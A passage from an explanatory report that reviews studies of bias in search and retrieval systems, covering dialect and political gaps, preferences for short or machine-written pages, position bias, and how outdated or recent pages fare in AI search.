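This doesn't prove that embeddings respond to political identity itself. BM25 uses only words, yet the adjustment reduced its gap only from 0.043 to 0.038, so the adjustment must miss much of the effect of wording. Tang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could distinguish left-leaning from right-leaning queries by their embeddings, with a score of about 85%. They note that this shows the embeddings contain the information, but not that it causes the gap.

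### Health questions in two dialects

The same study compared health questions written in African American Language (AAL) and what the researchers call White Mainstream English. The task was to find the doctor's original reply to each question among 112,165 replies from doctors on a medical advice site. A question scores 1 if that reply comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

Tang and colleagues took 4,999 questions in mainstream English and used software to rewrite each one three times with features of African American Language (AAL). All six retrievers did worse on the rewritten questions. The average loss ranged from 0.023 for Qwen3 to 0.051 for Nemotron. A loss of 0.05 would result if the right reply dropped from first place to second for one question in ten.

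The rewriting turned "How can the renal function be monitored in a patient" into "how might can that renal functions be monitored in one patient", which may be hard to search with because it is garbled. The researchers accept that the test probably overstates the effect of dialect.

They also compared 647 real questions that a classifier had identified as AAL with 659 in mainstream English. The gaps were larger for most retrievers, from 0.034 to 0.091, although the smallest, for BGE-large, could be due to chance. But the two sets of questions came from different patients with different problems. The words most typical of the AAL group included "periods" and "baby", which reflect what people were asking about rather than how they spoke. Translating the AAL questions into mainstream English helped only the weaker retrievers, so for the stronger ones much of the gap may come from the subject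 matter.

BM25's score fell by only 0.024 on the rewritten questions, less than that of every dense retriever except Qwen3, even though embeddings were supposed to make exact wording matter less. The embedding models' training data may have included too few medical questions in AAL for them to learn which phrasings mean the same thing.

### When following the asker is correct

The dialect gap is clearly a fault, because the patient needs the same answer however the question is phrased. The political gap is harder to judge, because how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate is a different question from how many people it would lift out of poverty. Right-leaning outlets may have covered job losses in more detail. If so, a retriever that returns more of their articles for the first question is working correctly.

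Tang and colleagues agree that adapting results to the user isn't harmful in itself, but they object to results that systematically confirm what people already believe. The gap they measured doesn't distinguish between the two, because an article can come from the asker's side and also be the best answer to the question. A fairer test might use questions with the same correct answer but different political cues, as the health test was meant to do for dialect.

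Zhao and colleagues view retrievers' insensitivity to the asker's position as a shortcoming. Their benchmark, PIR, has 7,494 queries that ask for a particular kind of result, such as a claim that opposes an argument or an article from a left-wing outlet. In the worst cases, adding such a requirement halved the share of searches that found the right document in the top five. The best model, a version of SimCSE, averaged 44.3% across six tasks, compared with 35.8% for BM25 and 33.2% for DPR. When queries asked for news from Colombia or Brazil, about 80% of the top results matched, compared with only about 20% for France or Guatemala, although the collection had equal numbers of articles from each country.

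These studies suggest that retrievers tend to favor documents that share the asker's view even when the query doesn't ask for them, yet often fail to return the right side when the query explicitly requests one. Both results make sense if retrievers rank documents by their similarity to the whole query. In a request for arguments against military recruitment in schools, most of the words describe the topic, and only "against" indicates the side.

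Zhao and colleagues tried to improve this by adjusting the query's embedding:

q′ = q − (q · p / |p|²) × p

Here q is the embedding of the whole query, p is the embedding of the part that states the perspective, and |p| is the length of p. The paper describes this as emphasising the perspective, but the formula removes the part of q that points in the same direction as p. It raised the average score from 44.3% to 46.0%, and adjusting the documents too raised it to 46.4%. Adding the embeddings of the topic and the perspective instead gave 45.8%, so the choice of formula seems to matter little.

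The effect on written text was larger. GPT-3.5 wrote essays for or against 30 propositions, using five retrieved documents for each. The researchers measured the correlation between the sentiment of each essay and the sentiment of the position it was meant to argue. The correlation was 0.16 without retrieval, −0.02 with ordinary retrieval, 0.21 with the adjusted embeddings and 0.39 with the correct documents. Documents from the wrong side therefore seem to have been worse than none. But 30 examples are very few, and sentiment is a poor measure of stance, since an essay can oppose a policy in positive language.

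### Changing the embedder to change the answer

If retrieved documents can slant a language model's answers, developers might correct a biased model by changing which documents it retrieves. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* with two kinds of question. Some could be answered by naming either a man or a woman, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" Others required the model to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement.

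They measured bias in the same way everywhere, as the share of documents or answers on one side minus the share on the other. A score of −1 means entirely male or liberal, and 1 means entirely female or conservative. They expected the parts of a system to combine as

R = s × E + L + ε

where R is the bias of the final answers, E the bias of the documents that the embedder retrieves, L the bias of the language model without any documents, and s how strongly the model responds to what it reads. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as the quality of the documents.

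The researchers trained 120 versions of a small embedder to favour women or conservative views to different degrees. For each kind of question, they connected 20 versions to six language models, which received one retrieved document per question. The bias of the answers rose roughly linearly with the bias of the embedder.

A neutral embedder usually didn't produce neutral answers. With Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, the answers named men and women equally often only when the embedder's score was 0.32, meaning that the share of documents about women was 32 percentage points higher than the share about men. On the political questions, the score needed for neutral answers was 0.04 for the same model, 0.40 for the smallest Llama, 0.53 for Mistral and −0.22 for Gemma 27B.

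The straight line is useful for predictions, but the equation explains less than it appears to. Without documents, Llama 405B had a political bias of −0.81. If that were the starting point, an embedder score of 0.04 could not have brought it to zero, so ε must have been about 0.8. Merely giving the model documents probably changed its answers a great deal.

Retraining reduced the embedder's general accuracy modestly at most. On a general test of whether the top result was relevant, the original scored 0.526 and the retrained versions that led to neutral answers scored between 0.481 and 0.528. Small changes to the mix of documents in the collection did not change which embedder worked best. However, Kim and colleagues offer no way to find the right embedder for a new system without testing it, and a developer who replaced the language model would have to start again.

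Embedders also start with different biases. Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) compared how nine models associate occupations with words for men and women in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*. Llama 2 placed every occupation tested closer to the female words, while Google's BERT placed most of them closer to the male ones. The researchers tested only associations between words, which may not predict what a model retrieves, but their results suggest that a correction designed for one embedder could worsen the bias in another.

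This method makes answers more neutral by making the sources less balanced, a drawback for readers that the scores don't measure. Someone who asks a political question might get a neutral summary, but if they open the source, they are more likely to find an article selected for its political lean.

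## Experiments on wording, length and machine-written text

Two pages can give the same correct answer and still get different embedding scores, partly because of features unrelated to truth or authority, such as the page's length, where the answer appears, and whether a person or a machine wrote it. Most experiments on these features change one and keep the facts the same.

### Short pages, early answers and repeated names

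In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues built pairs of documents from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had already marked the sentence that states each fact. Each test used 250 questions, with one pair per question. In four of the tests, both documents in each pair contained the answer.

| Preference | Version that scored higher | Version that scored lower |
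|---|---|---|
| Short pages | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Early evidence | The answer sentence at the start | The answer sentence at the end |
| Repeated names | The answer plus two sentences that name the subject | The answer plus two sentences that don't |
| Literal matches | The page uses the same form of a name as the query, such as "US" | The page uses another form, such as "United States" |

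All six dense retrievers tested had all four preferences. The researchers measured each preference with a t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value above 1.97 is unlikely to be due to chance. For literal matches, the t-statistic was about 14 for a version of Contriever trained on labelled examples and 17 for another retriever, Dragon+. This preference was very consistent, but a t-statistic doesn't measure how many places a page would lose in real search results.

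Fayyaz and colleagues did not test BM25, but its formula also gives higher scores for brevity, repetition and literal matches. Exact wording probably affects BM25 more than embeddings, as the synonym test by Weller and colleagues suggested. However, BM25 does not favor early evidence. It ignores word order, so moving the answer to the end of a page leaves the score unchanged.

The preference for short pages probably comes partly from compressing a whole text into one embedding, which some retrievers do by averaging the vectors of all the tokens. Suppose all sentences are equally long, a query and the sentence that answers it both have the vector (1, 0), and every unrelated sentence has the vector (0, 1). The answer sentence alone has a cosine similarity of 1 to the query. Adding one unrelated sentence lowers the similarity to 0.71, and adding eight instead lowers it to 0.12. Real encoders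 adjust each token's vector to its context, so the similarity doesn't fall by exactly these amounts, but unrelated text still lowers it.

### When the page with the answer loses

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these features in one test, comparing a document that contained the answer to a question with a "foil" that did not. One question was "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?"

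| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| Foil | The game's title twice, then "Assassin's Creed Unity received mixed reviews upon its release." |
| Document with the answer | Four sentences from an article on Isa, a town in Nigeria; a sentence saying that Ubisoft published the game; the same four sentences again |

The document with the answer scored higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the 250 pairs, depending on the model. ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever than most of the others, did best. ColBERTv2, which keeps several vectors per document, reached 7.6%. The researchers also added a sentence with a false answer to each foil, naming Electronic Arts as the publisher in this example. Five of the six retrievers tested scored the false document higher every time, and the sixth did so 98.8% of the time.

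These are extreme cases. Few real pages bury a fact about a video game in an article about a Nigerian town, and it is reasonable to rank such a page low for a question about the game. BM25 would very probably rank the foil higher in this pair too, because the foil is much shorter and uses the title three times. The test shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a page contains an answer, but it doesn't measure how often real searches fail this way.

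### Is position bias built in or learned?

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tested how an answer's position in a text affects retrieval, without rewriting any documents. The researchers grouped about 93,000 questions by where the answer began in a short Wikipedia passage. They also had a language model write questions about the beginning, middle or end of web texts of 500 to 1,024 words. A search scored 100 if the right passage came first, 63 if second, 50 if third and 0 if it missed the top ten.

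| System | Short passages, answer in first 100 characters | Short passages, answer after 500 characters | Longer texts, beginning | Longer texts, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 85.2 | 71.1 | 86.1 | 82.1 |
| BGE-M3, one vector | 84.5 | 74.6 | 88.6 | 80.4 |
| voyage-3-large | 89.9 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
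| ColBERTv2 | 91.9 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 64.3 |
| BGE reranker | 93.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

OpenAI's model beat BM25 by nearly nine points when the answer came early in a short passage, but trailed it by more than eight when the answer came late. NV-Embed-v2 was fairly stable on both the short and the longer texts. The researchers also describe voyage-3-large as robust, but its score on the longer texts fell slightly more than the OpenAI model's. Rerankers were almost unaffected by the answer's position, so they can correct some of this bias in the lists they receive.

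Position bias may come from the design of the models or from their training data. Many developers train retrievers on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people labelled as relevant. The relevant text in this collection tends to come early in a document. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, separated the two possible causes by training the same models on different data.

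The researchers divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had GPT-4o-mini write questions answerable from only one of the thirds. They kept a question only if three rerankers all ranked the intended third highest. They then made four training sets of about 41,000 examples each, with the answers all at the beginning, all in the middle, all at the end or spread evenly across the three positions, and trained eight quite different models on each set.

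Every model's preference for early or late answers followed its training data. When the answer was in the first 100 characters of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. When the answer came after 500 characters, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. Before this training, some models had mildly favoured the end of a text and others the beginning, but it largely overrode both preferences.

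To measure how much position mattered, they used

sensitivity = 1 − (lowest score / highest score)

where the scores are a model's results for answers in different positions. A model that scored 0.60 at its best position and 0.45 at its worst would have a sensitivity of 0.25. Evenly spread training data reduced sensitivity by 56 to 87%. For GPT-2-medium, it fell from 0.592 to 0.080. But the comparison is with the worst of the three skewed versions of each model, so an ordinary retriever might gain less.

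Position bias therefore seems to be mostly learned, at least under these conditions. The training questions were synthetic, and Yu and colleagues left out the hard negatives that commercial developers usually include. Developers may have little incentive to fix the bias, since the more biased models scored higher on standard benchmarks. Models trained on early answers averaged 0.393 across three test sets, compared with 0.345 for those with balanced training, because two of the sets have most of their evidence near the beginning of the text.

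### Rare names

In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues tested DPR on simple questions about people, places and organisations. They generated up to 1,000 questions for each of 24 kinds of fact. They measured the percentage of questions for which the top 20 passages contained the answer.

| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Real Google questions | 80.1 | 64.4 |
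| All the simple questions | 49.7 | 72.0 |
| What is the capital of [place]? | 77.3 | 90.6 |
| Who is [person] married to? | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| Where was [person] born? | 25.4 | 75.3 |

DPR did well on the most common names, measured by the number of Wikipedia links to them, but its accuracy dropped quickly as names became rarer. BM25 was much less sensitive to rarity. Rare names suit keyword search because few pages contain them, whereas an encoder whose training data rarely included a name may give several obscure people similar embeddings.

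Training can fix part of this. Training DPR on up to 8,000 birthplace questions about other people raised its accuracy on that kind of question from 25.4% to 73.9%. But a model trained this way found answers to only 62.8% of the Google questions, down from 80.1%. Adding a keyword score is simpler. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), a version of DPR trained on more data scored 56.6% on the same test, BM25 scored 70.8%, and the two combined scored 73.3%. Combining DPR with a second dense model trained to imitate keyword search scored up to 74.0%.

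Retrievers newer than DPR have related gaps. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested eight retrievers on randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects. For example, given a query about Romanesque architecture, a retriever had to rank a Romanesque church in the top 50 of 800 candidates. None of the other candidates was directly linked to the topic. Random ranking would succeed about 6% of the time, and Contriever averaged only about 11%. ReasonIR-8B did much better but still repeatedly missed some subjects.

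A simple statistical model could predict from a subject's embedding how often a retriever would miss it, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 between predicted and actual results. Adding background from Wikipedia to documents about hard-to-find subjects improved average results on three other tests. This would do little for subjects without a Wikipedia article, such as a village charity. The study didn't sort its subjects by fame, so it doesn't show that the missed subjects were the obscure ones.

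### Formal and informal writing

*Writing Style Matters* (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite Wikipedia passages in nine styles, including plain, technical, motivational and informal with emojis and slang. Each embedding model then ranked the original and its nine rewrites by similarity to a question the passage answered. The highest-scoring styles varied by model, but most models gave lower scores to informal and emotive versions. Many also gave higher scores to documents written in the same style as the query.

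Tone may not explain the whole result. The emotive rewrites were longer than the originals, so they may have lost partly because of their length. The slang version was about as long as the original but changed more of its words. Metaphors and personal anecdotes can also make a passage's answer less clear.

An earlier study, *ABNIRML* (2020), instead used human editors, who made informal sentences from Yahoo Answers more formal and formal ones less so. Two neural ranking models preferred formal text about entertainment and had no preference on family topics. A third had no clear preference on entertainment but preferred informal text on family topics. Older keyword methods usually didn't react to formality, so neural models can introduce a new preference for style, whose direction depends on the model and the subject.

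### The dispute over machine-written text

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai and colleagues (2023) reported that retrievers tend to rank text from a language model above human text with the same meaning. They found this preference, which they called "source bias", in two collections that paired human passages with machine rewrites. They suggested that machine text is easier to match to a query because it has a more focused meaning and less noise.

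Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, proposed a more specific cause. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gives to each word, based on the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Machine text usually has low perplexity because language models tend to choose probable words. For *Perplexity Trap*, the researchers had a language model rewrite documents with more or less predictable wording, then compared the perplexity of each version with its score from a retriever called ANCE. They concluded that retrievers overrate predictable text.

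Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, objected that earlier studies had examined only retrievers that had finished training. They tested the same models at several stages, mixing human passages with rewrites by the language model Llama 2, and measured

bias = 100 × (H − M) / ((H + M) / 2)

For the paper's NQ320K collection, H is the percentage of questions for which the correct human passage ranked first, and M is the percentage for which its machine rewrite ranked first. A positive figure means a preference for human text. The formula printed in the paper omits the division by 2 used in its reported figures.

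These are the results for Contriever on NQ320K, which contains questions people typed into Google.

| Training on labelled examples | Human version first | Machine version first | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO, the standard choice | 25.9% | 32.5% | −22.6 |
| NQ320K, human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% | +96.4 |
| NQ320K, machine rewrites | 22.1% | 36.7% | −49.7 |

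The same model could therefore rank either kind of text higher, depending on its training. When Xion and Nejdl scored the top five results instead of only the first, the bias was +6.0 before standard training and −6.5 after it. These figures are smaller than those for the first result alone, which suggests that the bias often changes which version comes first without removing the other from the top five.

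The results for other models are less clear. Xion and Nejdl tested four models before and after training on MS MARCO, using two collections for each. In seven of the eight cases, the trained model was biased towards machine text, but in three of the eight, training had shifted the model towards human text. Some of the models also became much worse at retrieval. One ranked the right human passage first for 33.2% of the NQ320K questions before training and only 11.2% afterwards. The evidence from Contriever, which improved with training, is the most convincing.

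They also tested the perplexity explanation by using each retriever's own encoder to measure how predictable the two versions were. If the explanation were right, the more predictable version should usually have scored higher. It did so only about half the time, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on one collection. This counts against a simple preference for low perplexity. But training for retrieval changes an encoder and may make it a poor measure of how predictable a text is, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of perplexity as measured by an ordinary language model.

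Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, investigated whether training on relevance labels causes retrievers to favor machine-written text. They scored 13 retrievers on 14 collections by subtracting machine text's share of the top five places from human text's share, giving more weight to higher places. Replacing a human passage in fifth place with a machine one lowers this score by 0.26.

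All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 collections, usually by less than 0.2. General-purpose embedding models varied, with GTE favouring machine text on 13 collections and BCE favouring human text on 12. Training Contriever on MS MARCO moved it towards machine text on 11 of the 14. The five label-trained retrievers still favoured machine text after the researchers lengthened the rewrites, so brevity alone doesn't explain the preference.

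Huang and colleagues think retrievers learn to use the typical features of passages labelled as relevant as a shortcut for judging relevance, and may therefore give machine text a higher score. In MS MARCO, the labelled passages are more predictable and use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection, and machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, similarly argue that retrievers learn to favour some documents whatever the query, because annotators label only a selected part of a collection.

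Two experiments by Huang and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, they trained retrievers using only other questions' relevant passages as negatives. The positive and negative passages then both came from labelled text, so the typical features of that text were less useful for telling them apart. The average lean towards machine text was 0.023, compared with 0.097 under the usual method, although retrieval also became less accurate. In the second, they calculated the average difference between the embeddings of machine and human versions, then removed that component from every passage's embedding. On five collections, this reduced the average lean of five retrievers by between a third and nine-tenths.

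The labels seem to be a real cause, but it is still unclear which features of the text matter. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and retrieval score was at most 0.033 in absolute value, which would explain about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Huang and colleagues accept that labels may not be the only cause. The perplexity explanation could also be partly right if retrievers learn from the labels to favour predictable text.

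All of these studies compare a passage with a rewrite of the same passage. On the web, a machine-written page more often competes with pages that say different things, and those differences in content could easily outweigh a small preference for machine-written wording. Finding out how often live products cite machine-written pages requires audits.

### What this could mean for different sources

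None of these experiments compared real health agencies with real content farms. The table separates what researchers tested from what the results suggest about types of sources.

| Kind of source | Tested | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Long reports | Most embedding models score a text lower when the answer comes late or unrelated text surrounds it | A short summary may outrank the report it summarises |
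| Specialist documents | DPR often misses rare names, and dense retrievers favour the query's form of a name | Technical papers and local notices may lose to general pages |
| Vernacular writing | Most models in one study scored informal rewrites lower | Forum posts and personal accounts may lose to edited pages with the same content |
| Content farms | Short texts, early answers and repeated names score higher, as does machine wording in some models | Mass-produced pages may outrank more careful ones |

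The inference about long reports is weakest for systems that embed each passage separately. Even in those systems, a paragraph from page 40 of a report may rank below a passage from a news article if the report's paragraph calls the subject "the drug" and the article repeats "aspirin" in every paragraph.

The experiments weaken the prediction that embeddings remove the disadvantage specialist documents face for using technical language. If the preference for literal matches extends from names to medical terms, the disadvantage shrinks but doesn't disappear, and the hospital's dated page in the aspirin example keeps some advantage over the official one. A water board's notice about a small town is most likely to be missed when a dense retriever works alone. In a hybrid system, a keyword match on the town's name could bring the notice back into the results.

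Embedding search could help people find vernacular writing, such as the forum post about a "little blood-thinning pill", which had no chance under keyword search. Even a low embedding score would be an improvement. But an edited page with the same information may rank higher because of its style, which would make people whose experience appears mainly in forums less visible. The studies of style changed only how documents sounded, so they can't be used to estimate how much real community knowledge disappears.

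Content farms can cheaply publish thousands of short pages with the favoured features, each repeating a name and answering one question in the opening sentence. Keyword search already rewards brevity and repetition, so embeddings would mainly add a reward for early answers and perhaps for machine-generated wording. A health agency could use the same format for accurate advice, and the retriever would favour it for the same reasons. To tell the two apart, a search engine needs information about the publisher, such as Google's site-level quality score.

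## How old and out-of-date pages fare

A page's age can help or hurt its ranking, depending on the method. Link-based ranking tends to favour older pages, while keyword scores and embedding similarity don't rise just because a page is newer. A page from 2014 that calls its advice "current" may match a search for "current advice" as closely as the page that replaced it.

Search engines can return an old page that a later decision or correction has replaced, or they can bury an old page that is still the best source. Measures against the first error can make the second more likely.

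### Two versions of one guideline

Suppose that in 2014 the health agency in the aspirin example recommended a daily dose to most people in their fifties, then in 2022 issued a new guideline advising them not to start. Both guidelines are still online and share most of their wording. In 2026, someone searches for "current advice on daily aspirin".

One way to favour newer pages is to add a freshness bonus to the similarity score:

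score = s + λ × d^a

Here, s is the page's similarity to the query and a is its age in years. λ sets the bonus's size, and the constant d, 0.8 in this example, controls how fast the bonus shrinks with age. The similarity scores below are made up.

| Page | Year | Similarity only | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old guideline | 2014 | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.867 |
| New guideline | 2022 | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.891 |
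| Report of a large clinical trial | 2017 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| Supplement seller's blog | 2026 | 0.820 | 0.860 | 0.920 |

Without a recency bonus, the old guideline ranks first, but so narrowly that a slight change of wording could reverse the order. The new guideline ranks first only if λ is between about 0.029 and 0.051. Above that range, the blog ranks first because it is the newest page. The right range would be different for another query. *Re3* (2025) describes a reranker that learns to adjust the balance between relevance and recency for each query.

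A filter that removed every page more than five years old would exclude both the old guideline and the trial report, which may still be the best evidence. A filter that removed only superseded pages would keep the report, but the system would need to identify the 2022 guideline as the replacement for the 2014 one. That can be hard to do from the text, because a revision may add, remove or rephrase many rules. *GVD* (2026), a system for managing collections of guidelines, treats two documents as versions of the same guideline only if each covers enough of the other's rules.

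The newest version isn't always the right one either. A lawyer in a dispute over events in 2015 may need the law as it stood then. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search, argues that without a date filter, a similarity-based retriever has no principled way to choose the version in force on a given day.

Part of the problem may be how encoders learn. According to *TEMPS* (2026), the language models behind most dense retrievers are not trained to distinguish between times. The paper adds that cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot express that a day falls within a year but not the reverse.

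### Tests with old and new versions

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a search returns an outdated version of a fact when the current version is also available. The test used 468 facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for, taken from the public database Wikidata. Each version was a short sentence, such as "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and Murshed stored the year separately. The queries asked for the current version.

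| Method | Current version first | Outdated version first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.0% | 59.2% |
| Embeddings | 46.4% | 53.0% |
| Embeddings with a freshness bonus | 78.4% | 20.3% |
| Embeddings, with the newer of the top two moved to first place | 92.5% | 4.9% |
| BM25, with the newer of the top two moved to first place | 93.6% | 5.1% |

Each fact had about two versions, so picking one at random would have been right about half the time. Embeddings did slightly worse than that, and BM25 did worse still. But the sentences didn't include the years, so neither method could use them. The test therefore shows that similarity can't make up for a missing date. Many web pages do print their dates, and embeddings might make some use of them.

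Moving the newer version to first place still left both versions in the top five for 97.4% of the queries. When Murshed gave these five sentences to a small language model without their years, the model answered 32.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.8% when the sentences were in their original order. With the years shown, it answered 95.7% correctly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated pages can cause a model to get questions wrong that it answers correctly without retrieval.

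Deleting the old version when a new one arrives avoids this conflict, but only if the system identifies both as describing the same fact. A method that looked for the person's or organisation's full name put the current version first 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9% of the time when later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Murshed designed the test for the memory of AI assistants, and its sentences are shorter and less varied than real web pages.

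Sometimes the replacement is much less similar to the query than the page it replaces. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of a security flaw in lodash, a programming library. If an engineer asks whether the flaw is "still unpatched", the notice that first reported it is a very close match. The note announcing the fix, which describes a new release and its version number, ranked 420th out of 2,300 documents, so a reranker that sorted the top results by date would never have received it.

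Bacellar tested three fields in which later documents formally cancel earlier ones. A search passed if its top five results supported the right answer and, for every superseded document they contained, also included a replacement. The two-stage method first finds relevant documents, then looks for later ones about the same product, case or drug.

| Documents | Dense retrieval | Two-stage method |
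|---|---|---|
| Software security notices | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| Overruled US Supreme Court decisions | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| US drug regulator's records | 6.4% | 77.4% |

These percentages would be too pessimistic for ordinary searches, where the most relevant page is usually still valid. But they show that a record of which documents belong together can matter more than a better similarity score. *VersionRAG* (2025) supports this with a system that indexes the order of a document's versions and what changed between them. Its accuracy on questions about software documents was 27 to 54 percentage points higher than that of ordinary retrieval.

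### Do rerankers prefer recent dates?

Many systems now use a language model as the reranker, and the model may treat a date as a sign of quality. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding false dates to passages. Seven models each reranked the top 100 BM25 results for 129 queries. The researchers then gave the last-place passage the date 2025, the one above it 2024, and so on until the first-place passage, which got 1926, and had the models rerank them.

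Every model shifted the top ten toward newer passages. The average shift ranged from 0.8 years for the largest Qwen model to 4.8 years for the smallest Llama. One passage moved 95 places. Ranking purely by date would have shifted the top ten by 90 years, so relevance still mattered far more than dates.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. The original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of those passages would have made the group newer, even if the model had ignored the dates. The experiment didn't include a comparison with the same date on every passage, which would have shown how much the order changed for other reasons.

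Fang and colleagues also tested four of the models on pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. They dated each model's preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked the model to choose again. The models switched to the passage dated 2025 in 8.9% to 25.2% of pairs. Adding any text might have changed some of these choices, since the passages were equally relevant. But the smallest Llama switched most often, and a quarter of pairs is a lot to attribute to added text alone, so at least that model probably preferred recent dates. The larger models were usually less affected, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

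If current rerankers also favor pages with newer dates, publishers could raise a page's ranking by changing its date without revising the content. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are already minor edits. They also warn that rerankers may rank older authoritative material too low.

Language models don't favour recent material in every task. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared models' citations in scientific writing with those of human authors and found that the models tended to cite older papers. The gap was largest, at roughly 1.5 to 3 years for five of the six models, when they cited a paper to contrast it with another.

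### How old are the pages that AI search cites?

*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, compared the age of pages cited by three AI search products with the age of Google's top results. The researchers ran 100 queries asking for rankings of consumer electronics and 100 for rankings of cars, and collected up to ten links per query. The percentages in brackets are the share of pages whose date they could find.

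| Product | Electronics, median age | Cars, median age |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days (93%) | 148 days (61%) |
| GPT-4o | 80 days (93%) | 162 days (73%) |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days (63%) | 217 days (43%) |
| Google | 130 days (62%) | 493 days (44%) |

AI search cited newer pages than Google on both topics, but the size of the gap is uncertain, especially for cars. The researchers could not find a date for more than half of Google's car pages, and if most of those were recent, the gap could disappear. When a page gave both a publication date and a later update, the researchers normally used the publication date, so a buying guide published in 2021 and revised last week would count as old. Google also returned more forum and social media pages in a related test, so differences in the types of site may explain part of the gap.

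*Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports the same medians for Claude, so the two papers probably describe the same data and should count as one study. It also gives the mean ages of Claude's pages, 117 days for electronics and 331 for cars, which are about twice the medians because a minority of the pages were much older.

Other audits also found that cited pages were fairly recent, but did not compare them with ordinary search results. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026) analysed about two million citations in answers to questions about business software. Both authors work for a company that tracks AI citations for its clients. Among cited pages that carried a date, the median age ranged from 5.1 months for Claude to 8.0 months for ChatGPT. For pages that list prices, which can go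 out of date quickly, the median was 3.3 months for Claude and 14.0 months for ChatGPT.

Moore and Dunne also found that older pages received slightly more citations than newer ones when other features were similar. The effect was about 3 or 4% for a typical difference in age. Pages that appeared during the six months of data collection had less time to gather citations, which might explain the effect.

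The age of cited pages also depends on the type of question. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the web and app versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. The median age of cited pages was 18 days for highly time-sensitive questions, 52 days for moderately time-sensitive ones and 101 days for the rest. Some of this difference may arise because people publish more new pages about fast-moving topics. But even within the same website, the pages cited for the most time-sensitive questions were about 45 days newer on average than those cited for the least time-sensitive ones.

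These audits tested whole products, so freshness rules, language-model rerankers or rewritten queries could explain the newer pages as easily as embeddings could.

### Current pages, outdated copies

AI search can give outdated information even when it cites the right page, because it may use a stored copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put up test pages, changed them and asked AI services about them again. OpenAI's service started giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while answers from Anthropic's and xAI's services could stay out of date for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had downloaded the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers still used the old one.

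The researchers also asked about public web pages showing numbers that only go up, such as the count of blocks in a cryptocurrency's ledger, so they could measure how far behind each answer was. Google's answers were almost always current, OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

A delay of this length matters a great deal when a water board corrects a notice about which streets have unsafe water, but hardly at all for a guideline that changes every eight years. Audits of page age would miss the problem because the cited page may carry today's date. They would also miss errors that a model makes without searching. For example, *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o with optional search said a boxer who had recently died was alive.

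### Old pages that are still correct

The evidence on superseded pages is much stronger than the evidence on good old pages that search engines rank too low. Murshed and Bacellar knew which version was valid, so they could count how often a search returned the wrong one. None of these studies counted how often an engine ranked an old page too low when it was still the best source. The test by Fang and colleagues suggests how this could happen, but it used false dates and passages that were not chosen for being the best sources on their topics.

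Page ages alone can't show whether a preference for newer pages is helpful, either. A median age of 62 days may be ideal for phone reviews, since last year's reviews don't cover this year's phones. The same preference could be harmful in a case like the council's 2009 page on fence heights.

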